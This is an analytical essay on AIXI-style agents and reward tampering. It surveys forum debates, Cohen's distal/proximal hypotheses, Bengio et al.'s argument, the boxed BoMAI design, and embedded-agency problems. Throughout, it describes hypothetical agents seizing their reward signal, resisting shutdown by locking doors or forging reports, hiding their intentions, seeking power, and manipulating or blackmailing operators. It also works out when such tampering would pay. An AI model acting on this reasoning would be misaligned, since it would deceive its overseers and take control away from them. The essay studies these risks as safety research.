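In 2012, participants in an online forum argued over whether anyone had shown that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. One objected that the informal argument was not a proof. He said that when AIXI is written out in terms of Turing machines, it has no option to "change the input wires" or to change the machine it runs on. He compared it to a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given statement. The space it searches contains proofs, not options such as "pick an easier theorem" or "stop proving theorems and be happy". He thought that anyone who wanted a program with such tendencies would have to build them in.

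His opponent replied that he meant changing the input while leaving the reward function alone. He imagined a robot that gets a high reward whenever its camera shows a happy puppy. In the laboratory, its best option is to follow the puppy around. If it has a printer and sticky tape, it can print a picture of a happy puppy and fix it in front of the lens. The robot then gets the maximum reward at every step, even though the function that turns pictures into rewards hasn't changed. He argued that if AIXI can rewire its inputs and doing so raises the reward, it will.

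The first participant was right that AIXI can't swap its sum for an easier one, and a prediction that it would "decide to be happy" misreads the formula. But the theorem prover is a poor comparison in another respect, because its search doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, whereas AIXI's actions affect which rewards arrive. The lack of a listed option called "change the input wires" doesn't show that AIXI can't change them. It has no listed option called "follow the puppy" either, because both are descriptions that people give to long sequences of motor commands.

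The second participant was right that an agent which values only its input will look for ways to set that input. But he treated the rest of the argument as easy. At one point his proof was that the reward function has a maximum and the world isn't already delivering it. That shows there is more reward to gain, but it leaves out how likely a takeover is to succeed, what it would require and what penalty it might bring. His argument also depends heavily on the condition "if it's possible", because AIXI acts on what its programs predict, and a robot that has never seen sticky tape may have no program that predicts what the tape would do. A third participant called the argument plausible but said he knew of no formal version of AIXI that reflected its real-world situation.

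Ring and Orseau had partly met that demand a year earlier. With their delusion box, an environment program can include actions that change the agent's input wires, and AIXI's formula stays the same. They had to assume that the box exists and that the agent has good reason to believe it does. The first participant's objection no longer applies under those assumptions, though his request for a proof was reasonable without them.

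Some participants asked whether a machine that had seized its counter would be dangerous or would just sit in a corner collecting its reward. The second participant imagined an asteroid that will destroy the machine in a few decades. An agent collecting 1 at every step would lose the reward from all later steps, so it has a reason to build a rocket and deflect the asteroid. He then replaced the asteroid with a human who plans to unplug the machine. The machine would have a reason to prevent that too. If the sorting machine has seized the counter with 990 steps to go and expects the operators to cut the power after 400, preventing the shutdown is worth up to 590 in reward. How it would do so depends on what it can do, how likely each method is to work and how the operators would respond. It might lock a door or forge a maintenance report. Concluding that it would use violence requires further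 premises about which method works best.

### What Hutter said

People on the same forum disagreed about what Hutter, AIXI's inventor, believed. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had criticised AIXI for years. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, he argued before Ring and Orseau did that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do. In a 2012 reply to a critic of the institute, he claimed that Hutter had come to agree, after some discussion with its staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

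Another participant asked Hutter, who answered that he had never said it and that these were mainly open questions. Yudkowsky replied that the denial should be public. He suggested that Hutter might have changed his mind and forgotten, but allowed that his own memory might be at fault. He did recall Hutter responding to the concern by proposing a variant of AIXI that discounts the future very steeply. Such an agent would sit in its box and press its own button, and would act against people only if it expected a disturbance within the next few seconds. Carl Shulman seemed at first to support the story, but he had overheard Yudkowsky talking to a different researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber. The exchange produced no record of the original conversation, so the claim rests on Yudkowsky's memory, which Hutter disputes.

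Hutter's publications, which are easier to check, don't contain the concession. His *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which he cited in his reply to the participant, asks whether AIXI will "take drugs (i.e. hack the reward system)" and whether it will manipulate or threaten its teachers. He leaves both questions open but says that the theory of AIXI could eventually give definite answers. One forum participant reported a 2010 talk in which Hutter said he could prove for some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not wirehead.

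Hutter guesses that AIXI would leave its reward system alone, but not out of loyalty to the teacher's purpose. In the same list of guesses, he says AIXI would probably commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever afterwards, and probably would not if it expected minimal reward. An agent that would kill itself for a high enough reward would also take over the counter for one, provided it expected the high reward to continue. So Hutter and Yudkowsky seem to disagree less about AIXI's formula than about the numbers that go into it, above all how long the high reward would last.

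Hutter was less reassuring about the manipulation of people. In 2003 he warned that any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate its teachers, and he called this a general problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI. The sorting machine has an owner and several technicians, and talking one of them into a setting that gives it more reward may be easier than reaching the circuit board with its arm.

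## Whether an agent can learn what the reward stands for

The threshold calculation assumed that the sorting machine believes the counter determines its reward, but the machine may not believe this. A machine that has never touched the counter has only seen items land in the right bins and rewards arrive. It could just as easily conclude that correct sorting determines the reward, and then it would expect to gain nothing by writing to the counter.

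Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent might conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, rather than by the task it was rewarded for, and that no observation could refute this. Hutter had guessed in 2012 that AIXI would leave its reward system alone. But *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) states that AIXI would eventually seek power to control its own reward, and that this follows straightforwardly from the instruction to maximise reward.

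### Two explanations of the same rewards

Michael Cohen, the lead author of both papers, explained the 2022 argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and a computer passes it to an agent as reward. The box sets aside the problem that nobody knows how to measure the goodness of the world. Even so, the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

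- On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. More generally, reward tracks the state of the world that the signal reports.
- On the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees. More generally, reward tracks the signal itself.

For the sorting machine, the distal hypothesis is that $r_k$ is a tenth of the number of items it sorted correctly in step *k*, up to a limit of 1. The proximal hypothesis is that $r_k$ is whatever the counter holds. (Each link between the bins and the planner, such as the wire or the input circuit, gives rise to its own proximal hypothesis.) Under both hypotheses, the machine's formal goal is a high sum of $r_k$, and it is uncertain only about what makes $r_k$ high.

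Both hypotheses fit the past perfectly because the counter has always matched the bins, but they predict different rewards if the two stopped matching. In Cohen's example, the agent can hold a paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will then match the number on the paper, because numbers reach the agent only through the camera.

Anyone who knows the wiring can therefore predict the outcome of such a test. If the sorting machine writes to the counter, the reward will follow the counter instead of the bins. If it later clips a battery to the wire, the reward will follow the wire, whatever the counter shows. These tests can only move the machine's explanation of its reward away from the bins and towards its own input.

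### A test that takes one step

Suppose the machine starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and then sorts honestly for 1,000 steps. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every reward it receives, so the machine still gives each of them 0.5 at the end. Another million steps of honest sorting would not change these probabilities.

The machine now spends one step writing 1 to the counter and sorts nothing. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. Suppose each also allows a 1% chance that a glitch produces the other reading. A reward of 1 arrives, and the probability of the proximal hypothesis becomes

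$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 0.99.$$

A second test with the same result raises it to 0.9999. AIXI's formula requires a program to reproduce the past exactly, so the distal program would be eliminated after one test unless it contained extra code to explain the exception.

The machine's new belief is true, because the counter does determine $r_k$. The owner can only object that she never wanted the machine to care about $r_k$ for its own sake, and better learning would not fix that.

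### Six assumptions

The test settles the question only for a machine that runs it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen went through six assumptions that lead from an ordinary reward maximiser to one that takes lasting control of its reward:

1. A very advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
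3. It does not start out considering the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses cost it little.
5. With a rich enough range of actions, taking over the world is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and adopt the proximal hypothesis. The last two are about what it can do with that knowledge.

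**Hypotheses about reward.** In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen defends the first assumption by arguing that a very advanced agent should think of the proximal hypothesis because people already have. But a trained program may not form hypotheses about reward at all. His interviewers compared training to breeding from whichever dog in a litter performs a task best. The descendants get good at the task without needing to know that a breeder was selecting them. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation.

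This is a good reply for agents that have to pick up new goals as they work. It is weaker for a machine that only ever sorts glass, because Cohen accepts that a program could do some narrow tasks well without reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve. Without the first assumption, the rest of the argument doesn't apply, though the machine might still discover the counter by accident.

The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly aim at other things. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only through lives that people actually live. It has had no time to adapt human motives to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations that have never come up.

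**Rational planning.** Cohen doesn't regard the second assumption as certain, because he has designed an agent that violates it. That agent judges each course of action by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. With the two hypotheses above, it would value a step of writing to the counter at 0, as the distal hypothesis predicts, and a step of sorting at 0.6, so it would keep sorting and never learn which hypothesis is correct. Cohen claims only that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will tend to produce agents that value information. If it doesn't, an agent could hold both hypotheses indefinitely and have no plan to test them.

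### How strong a bias would have to be

The third assumption is probably the most important for a designer, because it fails in some familiar cases. In Cohen's example of a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis, while the proximal alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a physical process that turns the result into a number. The alternative is so much more complicated that a rational agent would spend no time on it. But a machine that works among cameras and computers already needs to model them, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

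The sorting machine shows how large the bias would have to be. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 a step by sorting. The test takes one step and is conclusive, and if the counter turns out to determine the reward, the machine can collect 1 at every later step without interference. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the proximal hypothesis. Sorting to the end is worth 600. Testing is worth $1000q + 599.4(1-q)$, which is more than 600 when

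$$q > \frac{0.6}{400.6} \approx 0.0015.$$

AIXI halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. If the proximal program were 9 bits longer than the distal one, $q$ would be about 0.0019 and the machine would run the test. At 10 bits, $q$ would fall to about 0.001 and the machine would leave the counter alone. With a million steps left, the designers would need a difference of 20 bits to prevent the test. A fixed difference therefore protects less as the agent plans further ahead, though each extra bit roughly doubles the horizon it can cover.

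An accident could also undo the bias. Suppose the proximal hypothesis starts 10 bits behind, and a falling bottle knocks the circuit board so that the counter jumps to 1 while the bins stay empty. At the earlier glitch rate of 1%, that single reading raises $q$ from 0.001 to about 0.09, which gives the machine ample reason to run its own test.

One of the interviewers suggested teaching the bias directly. During training, the designers could hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replied that these lessons fit equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. The lessons make the proximal hypothesis a little longer without changing the distal one. He thought many such moves might add up to a large enough bias, and he wanted people to investigate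 this. So he leaves open whether designers can break the third assumption, but claims they would have to do it on purpose.

### What the test costs, and what comes after it

Anyone who denies the fourth assumption has to explain why a clever agent could not find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. The sorting machine could run one by sorting six items as usual and adding an extra 0.1 to the counter. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal one predicts 0.7. If the arm has time for both jobs, the machine loses no reward whichever hypothesis is right.

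The operators' response matters more than the lost time. At equal odds, with 1,000 steps to go, the one-step test stops being worthwhile once the machine expects at least a one-in-four chance that they will catch it and switch it off for good. Cohen grants that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would also find experiments not worthwhile, but because this test takes only one step, the agent would have to be very short-sighted. At equal odds, the sorting machine would test with two steps left but would leave the counter alone on its last step. If the fourth assumption fails, the machine remains unsure whether its reward stands for the bins or the counter, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to tamper deliberately.

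A machine that has run the test knows that the counter determines its reward, but it may not be able to exploit this. The fifth assumption is by far the boldest of the six. The interviewers observed that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked why the agent wouldn't do something smaller, such as seal its room and keep showing the camera pieces of paper. Cohen's answer extends the asteroid argument from the 2012 forum debate. The agent will take more resources if they would raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward for a million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. He believes that the competition for energy would eventually leave people with none to grow food.

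They also asked why the agent wouldn't just edit its own memory, which sounds much easier than conquest. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so editing its memory without controlling its surroundings would be a poor way to get long-term reward. If the agent cannot take over the world, the same risk of shutdown should keep it working honestly, and Cohen doubts that the argument would hold for moderately advanced agents. But he assumes that people will notice and will switch the agent off. In the threshold calculation, when operators only repaired the counter and let the machine go back to work, it had good reason to try tampering even at very low odds of success. Denying the fifth assumption therefore rules out the catastrophe, but it rules out small-scale tampering only if detection is likely and the penalty is severe.

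The sixth assumption is that people would lose the contest, but they might do better with other AI systems as guards. Cohen replied that any guard advanced enough to matter would also satisfy the first four assumptions and would want control of its own reward. The agent could offer to arrange maximum reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. The offer would work only if the guards were reward maximisers of the same kind. A guard strongly biased towards its own distal hypothesis would find the offer worthless, because on that hypothesis tampering yields no reward.

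### Tampering as the optimal policy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and others, makes a stronger claim. Reinforcement learning theory places the mechanism that provides the reward outside the agent's environment, so the agent can influence its reward only by changing the things the mechanism measures. On a real computer, the reward is a value in a memory location, and that location is part of the world a general-purpose agent acts on.

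On this argument, every past success put a high value in that location. An agent that understands how its training works can see this common cause behind all its different tasks, and can infer that changing the location directly would be enough. Doing so would earn the maximum reward at every step, even when the agent could find no way to do what people asked. The policy with the highest long-term expected reward is therefore to tamper and make sure nobody stops it. Bengio and his co-authors class tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Yet they also argue that it is the "uniquely *correct*" way for the agent to generalise from its past rewards.

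In the 2022 argument, the agent learns what the signal stands for by interfering with it. In the 2025 version, the agent can infer this from what it knows about computers and machine learning, without an experiment. The difference matters for an agent that people watched closely during training and that never had a chance to tamper. It also matters after training ends, because Bengio and his co-authors note that a trained agent goes on pursuing the rewards it anticipates even if none ever arrive. An agent that receives no rewards could not run the sorting machine's test.

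The threshold calculation already gave the agent a reason to wait until tampering had a good chance of succeeding. Bengio and his co-authors add that the agent would hide its intentions and protect itself while it waited, so the prospect of tampering gives it a reason to deceive people before it tries.

Tampering is "correct" only by the standard of long-term expected reward, and only if the agent has the means to carry it out and keep it going. The past rewards don't favour it, since both hypotheses fit them equally well. For the general result, Bengio and his co-authors rely on the 2022 paper and describe its assumptions as mild. Cohen's own examples make them look less mild, because the third assumption fails for a chess program, the fourth for a short-sighted agent and the second for one of his own designs. The 2025 argument is convincing about which policy would score highest for a capable,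 far-sighted agent whose goal is reward. It doesn't show that training would produce an agent with that goal, or that a learning algorithm would find the optimal policy.

### An agent in a sealed room

The 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed to avoid this conclusion. Like AIXI, it considers an enormous range of possible environments, and no computer could run it. It acts in separate episodes and, in each one, maximises only that episode's rewards.

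During an episode, BoMAI's computer and a human operator share a sealed room. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI tries to maximize only the rewards from the current episode, and these are all settled before anything it said can affect the outside world, so taking over the world would not increase its reward.

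Cohen and colleagues sketch a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the layers of concrete. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole apparatus.

BoMAI also needs a safe way to explore. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses its actions. The probability of such an episode rises with the amount BoMAI expects to learn from it. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's episodes become rarer and rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities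 BoMAI considers.

### The assumption about memory

The room guarantees safety only if BoMAI believes that outside events can't affect its rewards. Cohen and colleagues noticed that an accurate world-model could contradict this belief. When the door opens, the rewards for the episode exist as values in the computer's memory. BoMAI might suspect that the stored value counts rather than the number the operator typed, which is an early form of the proximal hypothesis. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory cell. If nobody has ever altered that memory, the past data fit both ideas equally well.

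BoMAI has a built-in bias against world-models in which the outside world affects the current episode's rewards. Each world-model has a fixed number of memory cells, $\ell$, for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where the designers choose $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world affects the current episode's rewards has to simulate that world during the episode, which should take more memory than simulating the room alone. If it takes 20 more cells and $\beta$ is 0.5, the model starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that simulates only the room. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it starts with $10^{-20}$ of that weight.

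BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model at the start of each episode, written $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for episode $i$. A model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside effects of the current episode's actions. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\exists i_0 \ \forall i > i_0 : \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1.$$

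For any probability below 1, the designers can choose a $\beta$ small enough that, with at least that probability, BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards. The theorem gives no number for that episode. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that BoMAI will learn early on that it will get no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

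The theorem depends on the paper's "space requirements assumption", that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The paper supports this with data on ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, it uses the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Larger environments tended to need larger networks, which ranged from 8 to 1,600 units wide. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it is quite noisy. Two versions of the same walking task, with the same number of state variables, used networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. The data also doesn't include the comparison that matters, between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the world around it.

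Outsiders also criticized the starting weights. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists objections for which Cohen paid small prizes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, received $90 for an objection about the consequences of weighting a world-model by how concisely its Turing machine can be described.

### The operator inside the room

BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, but it has a strong incentive to influence the person who types the rewards. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its answers will be convincing, but correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. The rule about the door can make this worse. If the operator smells smoke and asks whether to leave, BoMAI may well earn more reward by answering "no", since leaving sets the rewards for the rest of the episode to 0.

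"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats deception by its proposed agent, BoMAI, as a tolerable failure, because people can discover a faulty answer, learn from it and try again. After a bad proposal, a team of operators could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against the new proposal, and so become better judges over time. The paper treats blackmail as a greater concern, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. It argues that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

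That answer relies on the operator knowing that something is wrong. An operator whom BoMAI had flattered or talked into a strange belief would leave thinking the session had gone well, and might repeat what he had heard to other people. In the interview, Cohen said that this kind of manipulation would be bad but not a disaster, since BoMAI has no reason to steer what the operator does afterwards and the damage would be limited to one person's brain. That lack of incentive is a real advantage over AIXI, which would plan for everything the operator might do later. But the damage may not stay limited to one person, because the purpose of the design is for the operator to come out and tell everyone else what he has learned.

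## What changes when the agent's hardware is part of its world

BoMAI's designers worried that the agent might alter the memory cell that stores its reward. A real agent's computer also stores its past percepts and the program that chooses its actions, and a robot arm or a technician can alter those too. AIXI's formula can treat the reward cell as part of the world, but it treats the program that chooses actions as outside the world.

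### Outside every environment

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention that AIXI is often compared to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Similarly, each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and doesn't need to model how they are chosen, because the maximums in AIXI's formula supply them.

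A program can still describe much of the recycling hall, including the sensor, the counter, the wire and the circuit board on which the sorting machine's planner runs. It can describe another controller taking over the arm, or a forklift cutting the cable to the arm at step 500, after which the program's output no longer depends on the actions it receives and the reward is 0. AIXI can give weight to all these programs when it plans. But in each case its calculation still takes a maximum over actions at step 501, choosing the one with the highest expected sum of $r_k$, even if nothing in the hall responds to that action any more.

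No program among AIXI's hypotheses can describe an event that changes how AIXI chooses its later actions. Such a program would have to specify how the action at step 501 is produced, but AIXI's formula selects that action by maximizing expected reward over the possible actions.

AIXI's hypotheses also can't contain an exact copy of AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. A computer could run each hypothesis, or at least approximate it from below. A hypothesis could contain a machine that behaves very much like AIXI, but AIXI would treat that machine as just another object in its environment.

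### Input, memory and planner

An agent whose hardware is part of the world could alter three things:

- **Its input.** The sorting machine could write to the counter or hold the wire at 1. AIXI can represent this completely, because the change affects which percepts arrive.
- **Its memory.** The machine could overwrite a stored reward of 0.6 with 1. AIXI would gain nothing directly, since its rule adds up only present and future rewards. On real hardware, however, the false record would change which programs appear to match the past, and so would change later choices. The formula has no place for this, because it takes the true history as given.
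- **Its decision procedure.** The machine could change the planner itself, so that it looks fewer steps ahead or adds up a different variable. AIXI can represent the changed circuits but not the changed choices.

Calculations about changes to AIXI's memory or planner depend on whether it can understand its own hardware. The earlier calculations about taking over the counter didn't depend on this, because they involved only the input.

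### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI say that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it can't model an event that would disrupt its calculations. This is called the anvil problem. Suppose the sorting machine's computer sits beside a glass crusher, within reach of the arm. The machine has never crushed a computer, so some of its surviving programs may predict that doing so brings a reward of 0 forever, and others a reward of 1 forever. AIXI compares these predictions by the programs' weights, and its formula gives the computer no special protection. If the machine crushes its computer, it can't learn from the result.

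Defenders reply that an approximation to AIXI could learn accurate beliefs about its hardware without destroying it. Suppose the machine saw a similar machine stop moving after a technician crushed its controller. A short program that fit this observation might also predict that the first machine's arm would stop moving if its own controller were crushed. The machine would then expect no more reward after a crushing and would keep its computer away from the crusher. It might also conclude that its computer runs a program that maximises its reward signal, which would be another reason to defend the computer.

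The reply is reasonable and exposes a gap in the critics' argument, since the lack of a guarantee that AIXI will protect itself doesn't prove that it will destroy itself. But the machine has to learn about the danger before it does anything irreversible. Its owner could help with precautions that AIXI's formula doesn't provide, such as teaching it some physics before connecting a strong arm or putting a guard on the crusher.

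### Two games and a radioactive room

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described two games that an AIXI running inside its environment would play badly. He used AIXItl, a version that Hutter made computable by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. It would still be far too slow to be practical.

In the Precommitment game, a robot carries cargo worth \$1 and its partner, Omega, carries cargo worth \$100. Before trading, Omega inspects eight registers in the robot's memory, and it drops its cargo only if they hold a simple program that will obviously drop the robot's. A short fixed program can win this game, but AIXItl can't, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that sends out the robot's actions and can't rearrange the others.

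Some readers objected that any program would lose if its output couldn't reach the registers that mattered. Soares agreed that someone could connect AIXItl's output to its own code, but pointed out that the machine might then stop being AIXItl after one step. Hutter's theorems would no longer apply to it, and the new program might not even have a model of the world. The game shows that an agent's code can affect its rewards in a way that the formula omits, though it doesn't reveal a mistake in AIXItl's reasoning about its inputs.

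In the HeatingUp game, a robot can exploit its partner only after a long computation, which warms its processor. The partner has a thermometer and refuses to cooperate with a hot robot. The robot gets a payoff of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if the partner refuses, so it should avoid the computation. Soares argued that AIXItl can't avoid it, because it works through a vast number of programs at every step.

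Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds a similar game unconvincing. An approximation to AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs can learn that some of them lead to heat and lost reward. If it doesn't control them, the test is rather unfair.

He prefers Samuel Alexander's example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose careful work in such a room would earn a reward of 0.8 per step and work elsewhere earns 0.6, but a robot with flipped bits earns only 0.2. AIXI correctly learns that its bad actions caused the low rewards. It then plans to take good actions next time and goes back in. It can repeat this mistake indefinitely because it plans its future actions rather than predicting them.

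Wyeth and Hutter devised a fix that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates what it should have done at each earlier step, and treats any difference from what it did as the environment changing its action. The robot can then learn that the room corrupts its actions, just as it might learn that a motor is faulty.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent its own death without representing its hardware. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point at which an agent receives no more percepts. The agent then also stops acting, since it chooses each action after receiving a percept.

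The probabilities of all the possible next percepts would normally add up to 1. In AIXI's model they can add up to less, because some programs run forever without printing another percept and no general method can weed them all out. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

$$L = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)$$

Here $\nu$ is the model of the environment, $a_t$ is the latest action and $e_t$ is a possible next percept. If the possible percepts have a total probability of 0.97, the estimated chance of death is 0.03.

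Under Hutter's original rule, if a program stops printing before the end of the agent's lifetime, even the rewards it has already printed don't count. Martin and colleagues use a version that weights each reward by the probability that percepts continue until then. They prove that, for an agent maximising this value, the probability that percepts stop is equivalent to the probability of entering a state in which every later reward is 0. The designer doesn't have to specify that 0, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to the sum.

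Because death is always worth 0, the agent's behaviour depends on the range of its rewards. Suppose the sorting machine knows its environment exactly. It can get a reward of 0.6 a step by sorting for 1,000 steps, or put its computer in the crusher and die immediately. With rewards between 0 and 1, sorting is worth 600, so the machine sorts. If the owner subtracts 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0 and sorting is worth −400. Death is still worth 0, so the machine chooses the crusher.

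Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what the machine chooses, because it lowers every 1,000-step total by the same 1,000. But a life that ends at once has no rewards to lower. If the owner had instead modelled death as an explicit state and lowered its reward to −1 as well, death would be worth −1,000 and the machine would keep sorting.

The shift also makes taking over the counter no better than dying, even if the machine gains complete control, because the counter's highest reading on the new scale is 0. If the takeover takes 10 steps at −1 each, the machine's total is −10 at best, so it still prefers the crusher. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They warn that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it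 a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a considerable challenge.

These results apply to an agent that knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 1% risk of death at every step. After it survives 100 steps, the probability of the risky hypothesis falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, and after 1,000 steps to about 0.00004. AIXI can't correct this from experience because the evidence it would need is its own death, which it can't observe.

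AIXI may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it. If the machine never puts its computer near the crusher, a hypothesis in which the crusher is fatal and one in which it is harmless predict the same percepts, so the agent's experience can't favor either. A cautious AIXI can therefore stay cautious, while one that survives several real risks becomes overconfident. Death is defined only as the reward numbers ceasing to arrive, regardless of what they referred to.

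### Partially embedded agents

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe a range of agents between AIXI and one that is fully part of its world. They draw a diagram for each, with arrows from the agent's actions to everything those actions can affect. In AIXI's diagram, the only arrow from its actions goes to the state of the world. Each new agent can also affect more of the machinery that produces its percepts, rewards or beliefs.

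| What determines the reward | Tampering route that becomes worthwhile | Example in the recycling hall | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the world, through a signal within reach | Reward signal | Hold the reward wire at 1 | Yes |
| The state of the world, through a stored reward function | Reward function | Reprogram the counter to give 1 in every state | Yes |
| The agent's observations | Observation signal or observation function | Feed in a picture of full bins, or rewrite the camera software so that every scene looks like one | Yes, both |
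| The agent's beliefs | Stored belief or belief-updating rule | Write "the bins are full" into memory, or make every observation count as evidence for it | No |

Agents of the first two types can also corrupt their observations, but they have no reason to, because their rewards don't depend on what they observe. Majha and colleagues find it unclear whether a belief-based agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have any incentive to corrupt them, but they imagine one that can inspect its memory and edits the belief stored there.

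The experiments used Aslanides's AIXIjs tile for the reward signal and added tiles that changed the reward function, the observation signal and the observation function. After an agent stepped on one of the observation tiles, everything around it looked like a reward dispenser. The grids were 7 to 20 squares on each side. The agents sometimes failed to use the tiles, but they used them consistently when the planner looked far enough ahead.

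The experiments confirm that a reward-maximising planner uses several kinds of shortcut when its model includes them. They only partly test embedding, because no tile changed the planner. None of the six routes in the table affects the decision procedure either.

Majha and colleagues represent what reward should refer to by including in their diagrams a human designer who tries to write her own utility function into the initial reward function. But the agent maximises whatever the current reward function returns, and the designer's wishes have no further influence on it. Majha and colleagues define wireheading to include any action on the reward or observation machinery. They acknowledge that this can include useful repairs, much as the definition of tampering covers wiping dust off the sensor's lens.

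### Predicting its own actions

An agent that models its decision procedure as part of the world needs hypotheses about its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI takes the most direct approach, applying Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts instead of predicting percepts from actions supplied from outside.

When the agent's hardware is part of its world, its own actions become evidence about that world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, but one gives the agent a 90% chance of moving left and the other gives it 30%. If the agent moves left, the first hypothesis becomes three times as probable as the second, before any new percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, the action alone would leave them equally probable.

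Joint AIXI's model can fail to learn that the agent controls its own reward, even in a very simple environment where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. This is like a sorting machine that can write directly to its counter. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the model assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. For ordinary AIXI, that probability stays above a fixed positive level.

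In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence that causes the failure. Joint AIXI might never choose that sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail when choosing its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that the model eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes, if its probabilities are rescaled at every step to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for instance, become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but this remains open. Rescaling removes the shortfall from 1, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death, so a rescaled joint AIXI would have to represent death in some other way, such as a state with a reward of 0.

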